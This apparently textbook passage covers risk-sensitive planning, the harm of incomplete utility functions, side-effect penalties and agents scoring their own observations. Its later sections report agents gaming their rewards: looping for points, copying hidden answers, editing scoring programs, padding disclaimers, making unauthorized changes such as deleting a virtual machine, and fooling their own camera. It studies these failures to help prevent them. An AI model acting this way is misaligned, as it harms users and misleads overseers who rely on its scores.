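The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot repeatedly gives a swing door a hard push, and we ask it to choose between the goal that the door opens on at most *k* of the next 100 pushes and the goal that it opens on more than *k*. A competent agent chooses the goal that is more likely to succeed. If the door opens 80% of the time, the robot's choice will switch when *k* is around 80, so we can estimate the probability from the switching point. For *P* = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 6 percentage points when *n* = 101 and within 2 points when *n* = 1,001.

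The result requires long sequences of subgoals. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if it does so perfectly.

An experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agent received more training data, it could handle longer goals, and the recovered model became more accurate, with an average error roughly proportional to 1/√*n*. This happened even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about success.

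The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a transition model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It covers only fully observed environments, and it assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out permanent losses such as breaking an irreplaceable sample. The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If a fall has a probability of 1%, the estimate for *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1 could be off by 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence while treating the fall as impossible, and if a fall is harmful enough, that error would matter more than any other in the model.

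## Planning when the agent cares about risk

A planner that compares plans by their average total cost ignores how much the total varies. It rates a route that always takes 6 minutes the same as one that is equally likely to take 2 or 10 minutes, because both average 6. The delivery robot treats effort this way, since each unit of effort lowers its utility by the same amount.

A designer can make the spread matter by applying a utility function to the total. Suppose utility is minus the square of the total time. The steady route then scores −36, and the variable one scores −(4 + 100)/2 = −52, the same as a trip that always takes about 7.2 minutes. An agent is *risk-averse* if it always prefers getting a gamble's average for certain to taking the gamble. This is true exactly when its utility function is concave, which here means that each extra minute lowers utility by more than the one before.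 If each extra minute lowers utility by less, the function is convex and the agent is *risk-seeking*. If every minute lowers utility equally, the agent is *risk-neutral* and can compare routes by their average totals alone.

Seeking risk can be sensible. In *Utility-Based Planning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) imagine a contest in which robots race to find a coffee pot and only first place counts. A robot that is slightly slower than its rivals should take chances, because finishing last is no worse than finishing second.

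### Why past spending matters

Koenig and Simmons show that replacing each step's cost with its utility, while leaving the planner unchanged, usually gives wrong plans, because the utility of a sum isn't the sum of the utilities. In their example, a risk-seeking agent's utility is minus the square root of its total cost. Action A costs 0.48 for certain, and action B costs 0.10 or 1.00 with equal chances.

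| Already spent | Utility of A | Utility of B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.762 | −0.748 | B |
| 1.00 | −1.217 | −1.232 | A |

The two options are the same in both rows, but the best choice depends on what the agent has already spent. A planner that converted each cost separately would score A at −0.693 and B at −0.658, and choose B every time.

The effect is stronger with a deadline. Suppose a job has a utility of 1 if the robot finishes within 10 hours and 0 otherwise, so expected utility is the chance of finishing in time. The robot can finish the job with action A, which takes 5 hours, or action B, which takes 3 or 9 hours with equal chances. *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, by Koenig, Muise and Sanner, gives the similar case of a lunar rover that must reach a target before it exceeds its energy limit.

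| Hours already used | Chance of success with A | Chance of success with B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 (finishes at hour 9) | 0.5 (finishes at hour 7 or 13) |
| 6 | 0 (finishes at hour 11) | 0.5 (finishes at hour 9 or 15) |

The robot should choose the safer option when it has time to spare and the riskier one when it is behind. If an earlier stage of the job is equally likely to take 4 or 6 hours, this strategy succeeds 75% of the time. Always choosing A, which has the lower average time, succeeds only 50% of the time, as does always choosing B.

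### Adding elapsed time to the state

The Bellman equation assumes that the best action depends only on the current state. A designer can make this true again by putting the time used so far, *t*, into the state. The equation becomes

V(*s*, *t*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × V(*s*′, *t* + *c*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)),

where *c* is now the time the step takes. The planner subtracts nothing along the way. It applies the utility function once, at the end, when V(*s*, *t*) = U(*t*). This works for a utility function of any shape, including the deadline. In finance, the added quantity is the investor's wealth, as *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains.

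However, tracking elapsed time, like tracking a battery level, multiplies the number of states. Koenig and colleagues describe planners that instead store a curve for each original state, showing how its value changes with the time or other resource already used. Straight segments can approximate the curve from above and below, which bounds the error, but the number of segments usually grows as the planner works backwards.

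### Exponential utility

With one family of curved utility functions, the agent can ignore past spending. Let the utility of a total cost *C* be −e^(*kC*), where *k* is above zero for a risk-averse agent. If the agent has already spent *w* and the rest of the plan will cost an uncertain amount *X*, its expected utility is

E[−e^(*k*(*w* + *X*))] = e^(*kw*) × E[−e^(*kX*)].

The factor e^(*kw*) is positive and is the same for every action, so it can't change their order.

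For a risk-seeking agent, the matching function is e^(−*kC*). If *k* is set so that each extra hour halves the utility, action A scores 1/32, or 0.031, and B scores (1/8 + 1/512)/2, or 0.063. Four hours of past work divide both scores by 16, and six hours divide both by 64, so B is still better. Planning is easy because past work doesn't change the choice, but for the same reason exponential utility can't represent the deadline, where the robot has to switch from A to B.

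The planner now multiplies where it used to subtract. For the risk-averse agent, the equation is

V(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × e^(*kc*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)) × V(*s*′),

with V = −1 in every final state. In the risk-seeking version, each step multiplies the value by a number below 1. Koenig and Simmons treat this number as the chance that the task continues, with the remainder as a chance of dropping out for good. A planner that knows nothing about costs and only maximizes its chance of reaching a goal can then find the best risk-seeking plan.

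Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this shortcut has no other version. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The only continuous criteria that dynamic programming can optimize exactly, without a record of past rewards, are the average and exponential utility. The proof has two parts:

- The best choice in one state mustn't depend on what would have happened in other states. This amounts to the independence axiom, and it leaves only expected utilities.
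- Adding the same past reward to two options mustn't reverse their order. Among expected utilities, this leaves only straight lines and exponentials.

Exponential utility also keeps the agent's attitude to risk constant, whereas people usually become less risk-averse as they get richer, according to Koenig and colleagues. A very risk-averse agent may also be unable to compare plans. In an example from Koenig and Simmons, a robot keeps trying to stack a block, and each attempt takes a minute. Suppose every extra minute doubles the harm. If attempts fail at least half the time, the harm grows at least as fast as its probability shrinks, so the expected utility is minus infinity. A gripper that fails 60% of the time and one that fails 90% of the time then have the same expected utility, so the robot can't choose between them, although the first is clearly better.

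### Other ways to treat risk

Some planners handle risk without a curved utility function:

| Criterion | Score of a plan | Respects independence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Average utility of the total | Yes |
| Variance penalty | Average total minus a multiple of its variance | No |
| Worst case | Lowest possible total | No |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Average total in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 10% | No |

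A variance penalty can make an agent turn down a chance to gain points even when it has nothing to lose. An even chance of 10 points or 0 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. If the agent subtracts the full variance from the mean, the gamble scores −20, so the agent prefers a certain 0. But the agent prefers 10 points to 0, so by the independence axiom it should also prefer the gamble to a certain 0.

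The variance penalty is still popular in finance, where *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives the example of a fund manager whose yearly return is judged by its mean and variance. The penalty does no harm when total costs follow a bell curve, because minimizing the mean cost plus *k*/2 times the variance is then the same as maximizing exponential utility. It causes problems with lopsided gambles like the free gift.

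Worst-case planning ignores probabilities. A worst-case planner prefers a delivery worth 48 to one worth 42, but rates them equal if each carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fall worth −102, which violates the independence axiom. Koenig and Simmons show that exponential utility approaches this rule as risk aversion grows without limit. The rule is easier to defend when nobody knows the probabilities or an opponent is choosing the outcome. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to uncertainty about the utility function by training a policy to do as well as possible under the worst utility function within a set distance of the designer's estimate.

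CVaR is the average over a chosen share of outcomes, starting from the worst. If the share is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks it approaches the worst case. A designer should apply it to something like money or time, because utilities from a standard gamble already include the designer's attitude to risk, and applying CVaR to them would count that attitude twice.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

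CVaR can lead an agent to make a plan and then drop it. Suppose an agent cares about the worst 50% of cases. A coin toss gives it 2 points on heads. On tails, it chooses between 0 points for certain and a gamble that loses 1 or wins 2 with equal chances. (The payoffs come from a counterexample to independence by Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*.)

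| | Choose 0 on tails | Gamble on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the toss | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score after tails | 0 | −1 |

Before the toss, a plan to gamble ends in −1 a quarter of the time and in 2 otherwise. The worst half of its outcomes is an equal mix of −1 and 2, which averages 0.5, so the agent plans to gamble. After tails, the worst half of the gamble is a certain loss of 1, so the agent takes the 0 instead. Hammond warns about this inconsistency in his defence of independence. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) notes that robots generally face it when they apply a risk measure to the sum of all their costs.

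Defenders of CVaR have two repairs, which *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) calls nested and precommitted. A nested agent applies CVaR at every step, to a value that already includes its caution about later steps. This agent would plan to take the 0 and then take it, but its caution builds up with each step. Over ten tosses that each win or lose 1 point, the worst half of the totals averages about −2.5, while the nested score is −10, a total with a 1 in 1,024 chance.

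A precommitted agent keeps judging its plan by the worst half of outcomes as seen from the start. If the coin lands tails, all the remaining outcomes are in that half, so the agent judges them by their ordinary average and gambles as planned. Its attitude to risk therefore has to depend on what has already happened.

The two repairs differ. Shapiro and Li (2026) show in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that the average and the worst case are the only measures in the broad family containing CVaR that can be built up from measures of the same kind at each stage without changing the result. They also show that whether a plan counts as consistent depends on how the agent measures risk later. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, they construct later measures under which the agent would stick to it. This is a weak defence of any particular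 policy, since the measures are chosen to fit it.

Supporters of CVaR also argue that it accounts for how large the rare losses are. A rule such as "95% of trips must finish within an hour" treats the other 5% the same whether they take two hours or two weeks. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* reports that CVaR helps explain many people's choices in a standard two-step decision task. This supports using CVaR in models of people, but it doesn't show that a robot should choose the same way.

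### Planning with whole distributions

Ávila Pires and colleagues combine a running total with a planner that predicts the whole distribution of future rewards, whereas an ordinary planner predicts only their average. For each action, the planner adds the running total to every possible future result and scores the resulting distribution. It then takes the action with the best score. It works backwards through the task, as value iteration does. They prove that the planner can maximize any expected utility in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. It can also aim for zero chance of a negative total, which no utility function can express.

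The method can also maximize CVaR, even though CVaR breaks independence. If the agent cares about the worst share α of cases and *G* is its total reward, then

CVaR = max over *b* of (*b* − E[max(*b* − *G*, 0)] / α).

The term max(*b* − *G*, 0) is the amount by which the total falls short of a target *b*. For a fixed target, minimizing the average shortfall is an ordinary expected-utility problem. The planner solves it for many targets and keeps the best one, which is 2 in the coin-toss example. After tails, taking the 0 leaves the agent 2 short of the target, while the gamble leaves it 1.5 short on average, so an agent that keeps its target still takes the gamble, as planned.

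Endless tasks with discounting are harder to plan for. Suppose an agent can wait and earn nothing, or leave and earn 1, and its score is the probability of ending with more than 0. Waiting one more step never lowers that probability, provided the agent leaves eventually, so a planner that breaks ties in favor of waiting will wait forever. The guarantee for such tasks requires a utility function with no jumps and a limit on its steepness, so it does not cover the step function used for a deadline.

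Ávila Pires and colleagues also used these principles to train a neural network, which they tested on small grids. The starting value of the running total sets the network's target, so one trained agent can pursue many targets. For target totals of 7, 3 and −8, it averaged 6.95, 3.00 and −7.87.

In a test of CVaR, one exit gave a reward of 1. Another gave 3, but the agent could reach it only through a square with a 50% chance of a penalty of 2. The agent took the safe exit when CVaR covered only a small share of the worst cases, and chose the risky exit more often as that share grew. The test was mild, because even the bad result at the risky exit left the agent with about 1. In some runs the agent got no reward, because errors in estimating the best target made every action look equally good and it moved at random.

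## What happens when a cost is left out

A planner compares plans only by the terms in its utility function, so leaving a cost out has the same effect as setting it to zero. The planner will accept any amount of that cost for the smallest gain in something the function includes. If the delivery robot's function has no term for noise, for example, a silent route and an otherwise identical one that disrupts a lecture get the same score. If the noisy route saves even a tenth of a unit of effort, the robot will take it every time.

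Suppose a designer has 100 units of a resource to divide between *x* and *y*, and the true utility is

U = √*x* + √*y*, with *x* + *y* = 100.

An even split is best and gives 14.1. If the written function contains only √*x*, the planner puts all 100 units into *x*, and the true utility is 10. Here is what happens on the way if it starts with 10 units in *x*:

| *x* | *y* | Written utility, √*x* | True utility, √*x* + √*y* |
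|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At first both the true and the written utility rise, so a designer who checked only the early results would think the written function was working. After the halfway point, the true utility falls with each step while the written one keeps rising. The last unit adds 0.05 to √*x* but subtracts 1 from √*y*. This designer would do better with a planner too weak to get past the halfway point than with a perfect one.

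### When an omission is bound to do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when optimizing an incomplete utility function must make things worse. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best the system can do is 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the written function covers only revenue and engagement quality, the system raises those to about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to 0, for a total of 14.1. A feed that started at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, would end up worse than it began.

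Their general model makes these assumptions:

- The true utility depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each of them.
- All the attributes draw on a shared limit, so at the limit, raising one means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.
- The written function rises with every attribute it mentions, but it leaves at least one out.
- The robot keeps improving the written score until it gets as high as it can go.

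Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's utility function ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the function includes.

Their main theorem concerns how far true utility can fall. For any level of true utility, however low, the robot will eventually push true utility to that level or below, provided some unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. This holds for every incomplete written function exactly when, for each level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

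For example, suppose *y* can go below zero, as a debt can, and each unit below zero lowers the true utility by one point. If *y* can fall no lower than −300, the planner raises *x* to 400. Its written score doubles to 20, but the true utility is −280.

The harm shrinks or disappears if the conditions fail:

| Change to the square-root example | What the planner does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *y* can't fall below 40 | Raises *x* to 60 | 14.07, almost the best possible |
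| *x* and *y* have separate budgets of 50 | Raises *x* to 50 | No reason to lower *y* |
| True utility is *x* + *y* | Raises *x* to 100 | 100, the same as any other split |

In the second case, the planner has no reason to protect *y* either. The third case violates the compactness condition, because moving units from *y* to *x* never makes things worse. The theorem also does not establish how soon the losses begin, so a robot that stops early may do only good.

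### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained the agent on the score, assuming that this would teach it to race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

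The score did not reward finishing or penalize crashing. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. The loop earns points for the same reason that an agent rewarded for each rescue could gain by pushing a child into the water and then rescuing them.

The targets were a means of getting boats round the course, but boats earned points for them as if they were the purpose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can keep an agent from pursuing the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent then has to wait about 1,000 steps for another chance. Pursuing the goal yields about 0.1 per step on average. If the written reward also gives 5 for each step spent at a useful halfway point, the agent collects the most reward by staying there forever.

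### Side effects in language-model agents

Most language-model agents work from a written request, which leaves out far more than it mentions. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents do a job correctly but damage something else. In one task, the user asked for a script that appends one file to another and doesn't append the same text again if it is run twice. An agent met this condition by emptying the file the text was copied from, which the user had not asked it to change.

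To build the test, the researchers had language models make small changes to existing coding tasks and write a program to detect one harm in each. They kept a task only if an agent had both completed it and done the harm, and then chose the best 150 of 1,046. Four frontier agents that had no part in building the test completed 95% of these tasks on average, but only 37% without doing the harm. The share of tasks that an agent completed while doing the harm ranged from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8. These rates would be lower in ordinary work, because each task was chosen after another agent had done harm in it. But those earlier agents were weaker models, so the problem persists in newer ones.

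*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorized, and a program compared this list with what the agent did. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2%. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change.

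Many of these changes followed ambiguous requests, such as one to forward Alice's email about a plan when Alice had sent two. On these requests, any change a model made before asking for clarification counted as unauthorized. Without the ambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. A model's success rate was a poor predictor of how often it made unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal about 88% of the time, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

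### Shortcuts to a high score

A score may also leave out how the agent is supposed to earn it. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats its purpose. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on tasks in ten categories, from mathematics to board games. Most tasks made it clear that the agent should do the work itself, but contained a clue to a hidden answer. For example, an agent had to use visual details to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata pointed to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the clue didn't count as cheating, but trying to use the file did.

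Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average cheating score across the categories, at 11.2%, GPT-6 Astra scored 47%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, so it evidently knew the rule, but it opened the file in its next step. The researchers planted the opportunities, so the scores measure how often agents take a shortcut they come across, not how often shortcuts come up in ordinary work.

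*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports lower rates of reward hacking in 13 mostly older models, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The shortcuts included copying answers from leftover files, skipping required steps and editing the scoring program. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying model as R1-Zero, took shortcuts in only 0.6% of runs. In later training, V3 learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned by trial and error from rewards. This suggests that training on rewards encourages reward hacking, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

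### Charging for side effects

Since designers can't list every cost, some researchers add a general charge for disturbing the world. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state),

where the baseline is a state to compare with, *d* measures how far the world has moved from it, and β sets the exchange rate between disturbance and reward.

A simple choice for *d* is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But this gives any irreversible act the maximum charge, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead charge for every state that has become harder to reach:

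*d* = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0).

*R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s*, and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives values between 0 and 1, with lower values for trips that take longer.

Suppose the world consists of three vases, each intact or broken, which makes eight states. All eight are reachable while the vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts half of these states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and a third to 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but each vase adds only half as much as the one before, so the last of ten would add about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about.

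In one test, a box blocked the agent's way. On the shortest route, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushed it aside and could still move it afterward. An agent with no penalty took the shortest route, as did one penalized only for being unable to return to the baseline. An agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route.

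The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure:

| Baseline | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be broken |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent did neither |

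The first baseline penalizes the agent for changes that other people make. The second keeps penalizing it for saving the vase, which would have broken without its help. The third avoids both problems but can miss harm when doing nothing would be worse. For example, if the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment would cause a crash, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The agent must also compare predicted futures, because a vase placed on the belt breaks only later.

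Calculating reachability between every pair of states is impractical in anything much larger than these small grids. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, looks at goals instead of states. The agent gets

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

Here *R* is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could still achieve on an extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, an action lowers *Qᵢ* from 10 to 4 for one goal and raises it from 5 to 6 for another. The changes add up to 7 and the values after doing nothing add up to 15, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 7/15, or about 0.31.

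The extra goals can be random because spilled paint gets in the way of many different goals, probably including the one the designer forgot to write down. In one test, five random goals were enough. The method penalizes gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue goals, because disabling its off switch increases that ability, and penalizing losses alone wouldn't discourage this. The drawback is that the method also penalizes useful improvements.

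The size of λ is hard to choose. In those tests, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, and ending the episode reduced the value of every extra goal to zero. The penalty for reaching the goal was then exactly λ, so when λ was above 1, the penalty exceeded the reward and the agent never finished its task.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. In the best of four tasks, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. In another, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. In a third, it earned less reward than the ordinary agent. With a large enough λ, it stopped moving.

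Researchers have begun testing penalties on language-model agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favors for one team that harmed an absent team. A penalty for such harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the favors designed as traps, and reduced the share of favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers specified this harm in advance, so the result doesn't show that a general penalty would catch harms nobody has thought of. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) come closer to a general penalty. They replace the *Qᵢ* with scores from several weaker overseers, and raise or lower the penalty to keep bad outcomes near a target rate.

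### Ruling actions out

A designer can also set limits that no reward can outweigh. The planner then maximizes the written function subject to

*sₖ* ≥ *mₖ* for each protected attribute *k*,

where *mₖ* is the lowest acceptable value. Requiring *y* to be at least 40 in the square-root example brings the true utility to 14.07.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the strictest limit, which freezes every unmentioned attribute at its current value. Any gain in a suitably written score then raises the true utility too. If the robot starts with *x* = 20, *y* = 30 and 50 units unused, it can raise *x* to 70, and the true utility rises from 9.9 to 13.8. But if all 100 units are already in use, it can't raise *x* at all. The robot also has to know which attributes to leave alone, and the designer failed to write those down.

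General rules against irreversible change are too rigid for many jobs. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot forbidden from making its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, no matter how much someone wants one, because it would have to break eggs.

Limits are still the easiest remedy to add to present systems, because engineers can enforce them from outside the model. Thaman restricted what agents could reach in their environment, for example by removing a folder of precomputed answers. This cut the rate of shortcuts by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without lowering the success rate. An OpenAI o3 agent that had copied its answers from that folder did the task as intended once the folder was gone. Such restrictions work only for shortcuts that someone has noticed.

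*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two other guards. One gives each tool call only the permissions it needs. The other, *POLAR* (2026), scores how well later actions could undo a call and blocks calls that are hard to reverse. Calls that use something up for good or have effects outside the system score zero. An agent barred from every zero-scoring call would have the omelette problem again, since it couldn't send an email the user had asked it to send.

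### Treating the written function as evidence

The robot can also allow for mistakes in what the designer wrote. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the written function is evidence about the true one, and the robot reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(true | written) ∝ P(written | true) × P(true).

The key assumption, according to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), is that designers tend to choose functions that produce good behaviour in the environment where they test them. In symbols, P(written | true) is proportional to e^(β*V*), where *V* is the true utility of the robot's behaviour in the test environment when it follows the written function. A higher β means a more reliable designer.

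Suppose the delivery robot comes to a corridor with fresh paint on the floor. Crossing the corridor would save 6 units of effort. The written function has no term for paint, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to spoiling the paint having a cost of 0 points or 100 points.

If the designer tested the robot only in buildings without fresh paint, leaving out a charge for crossing paint made no difference there, so the omission is no evidence that paint doesn't matter. The probability that it matters stays at 50%, which gives crossing an expected loss of 50, and the robot goes round. If the test building did have fresh paint, a designer who cared would probably have seen the footprints and added a charge. If the designer was choosing between charges of 0 and 100, and β is 0.05, the probability that paint matters falls to about 1.5%. The expected loss falls to 1.5, so the robot crosses.

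The second calculation goes wrong if the designer overlooked the footprints. Krakovna and colleagues object that the method assumes the written function is right where the designer tested it, so it helps mainly with things that are new to the robot.

In some of the original experiments, robots encountered lava for the first time after training on other kinds of ground. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the method reduced reward hacking by making the robot cautious in unfamiliar states. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers who write a separate reward function for each of several environments. The robot treats each function as a separate piece of evidence, so the function for one environment may reveal a cost that the designer left out of another.

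All of this work predates today's language-model agents. It also requires a set of possible true functions and a prediction of how the robot would behave under each written function, which would be hard to supply for an office assistant. An assistant can do something similar by asking what an unclear request means, but current models are unreliable at this. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, every model was instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the models still acted first in 38.8% of those runs. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that none of its trained models learned to ask which contact a user meant.

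### Adding terms as omissions come to light

A designer who can't write a complete function can still correct an incomplete one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a rule for which attributes to mention at each stage. It uses each attribute's *sensitivity*,

(∂U/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂C/∂*sᵢ*),

which is the true utility gained per unit of the shared resource C. The designer mentions the most sensitive attributes, lets the robot work for a short time, and then checks again.

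In the square-root example, the sensitivity of *x* is 1/(2√*x*), so the scarcer attribute is the more sensitive one. *x* starts at 10 units, and the designer tells the robot to increase it. If they check after every 30 units, they find *x* at 40, let the robot continue, and then find *x* at 70, where the true utility has fallen to 13.8. They then switch the robot to *y*. More frequent checks would keep the robot closer to the best split.

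Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each stage improves the true utility if the steps are small enough and the robot never wastes resources. If the robot might destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the safest plan is to switch it off immediately. The designer must also be able to see the sensitivities, and the robot must not resist the corrections.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested the effect of stating a missing goal. They gave language models a small text version of the boat race, with one score the agent could see and a hidden score for real progress round the track. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.1 when it was not told the aim and 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps. A version of the model that reasons at length had a higher hidden score, 48.4, without being told the aim.

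Phan and colleagues found that adding a line such as "Don't cheat!" to the prompt could greatly reduce cheating but didn't reliably prevent it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work.

Developers already correct rewards during training. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. But correcting a reward can't undo permanent damage. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes a test on Microsoft's Azure cloud service in which GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake. Adding a penalty for deletions afterwards would protect other virtual machines, but it wouldn't restore the deleted one.

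### Do trained agents maximize the written function?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes a robot that maximises its written score. A planner with an explicit utility function comes close to this. Training instead strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and nothing in the process requires the finished agent to calculate the reward or to want more of it.

Some of the experiments support this objection. In Çağatan and Zhao's boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two squares, much like the boat in the lagoon. It earned only 9.4 points of observed reward, while the Qwen model that drove round the track earned 24.1, so a model that maximized observed reward would have driven laps instead. In SafeLife, adding a penalty for side effects raised the agent's ordinary reward by 11% in one task, which means the agent without the penalty had not been maximizing that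 reward.

If the objection is right, an omission may do no harm, because the agent may never find the high-reward loop during training. But adding the missing term may not help an agent that has already settled into a habit. Çağatan and Zhao trained small models on several of these grid tasks and found that they settled on a strategy with a small reward before discovering the safe one. Good behaviour can also be accidental. A Qwen model scored well on a test of whether it would let itself be interrupted, but only because it misidentified the shutdown square as an item to collect.

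It is hard to tell why the coding agent emptied a file. It was not receiving a reward at the time, so it may have been careless, or it may have been repeating a habit from training, where the reward depended only on the tests. Adding a penalty to the reward would address the second cause more directly than the first.

The objection weakens the prediction that an omission will end in disaster, but an agent can do damage without being a perfect maximizer. In the square-root example, a planner that stops at *x* = 90 is well short of its maximum but has lost a tenth of the best possible utility. Training also seems to be moving agents closer to maximizing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took far more shortcuts than its sibling, and Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less than current ones, even when they had found an opportunity.

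## Whether the function scores the world or the agent's picture of it

An agent cannot apply its utility function directly to the state of the world, even if the function leaves nothing out. It has only its observations, such as camera images, and the model it builds from them.

Suppose the delivery robot checks the laboratory bench through a camera. For an action cost of 1, it could hold a photograph of a delivered sample in front of the lens. Whether this trick pays depends on what earns the 50 points:

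| What earns 50 points | Score for using the photograph | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A camera image of the sample on the bench | 49 | Fooling the camera counts as success |
| A variable in the robot's model, "sample is in the laboratory" | −1 | The variable may not match what the designer meant |
| The sample really being in the laboratory | −1 | The robot can only estimate this |

A quick delivery is worth 48, so a robot that scores camera images will stay in its dock with the photograph. A robot that scores the variable in its model, or the real sample, gains nothing from doing this, because its model records that it is holding a photograph.

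Those last two robots behave differently when the model is wrong. Suppose the robot's map labels a storeroom as the laboratory. If the utility function scores the variable in the model, leaving the sample in the storeroom earns the full 50 points, and the robot has no reason to check the label. If the function scores delivery to the real laboratory, the robot should allow for an error in the map. With a 10% chance of an error, and 0 points for a sample in the wrong room, a delivery has an expected value of 45 points before action costs. The robot would then give up as much as 5 points to find out which room is right.

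### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study a general version of the photograph trick. They imagine a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which runs every observation through that program before the agent receives it.

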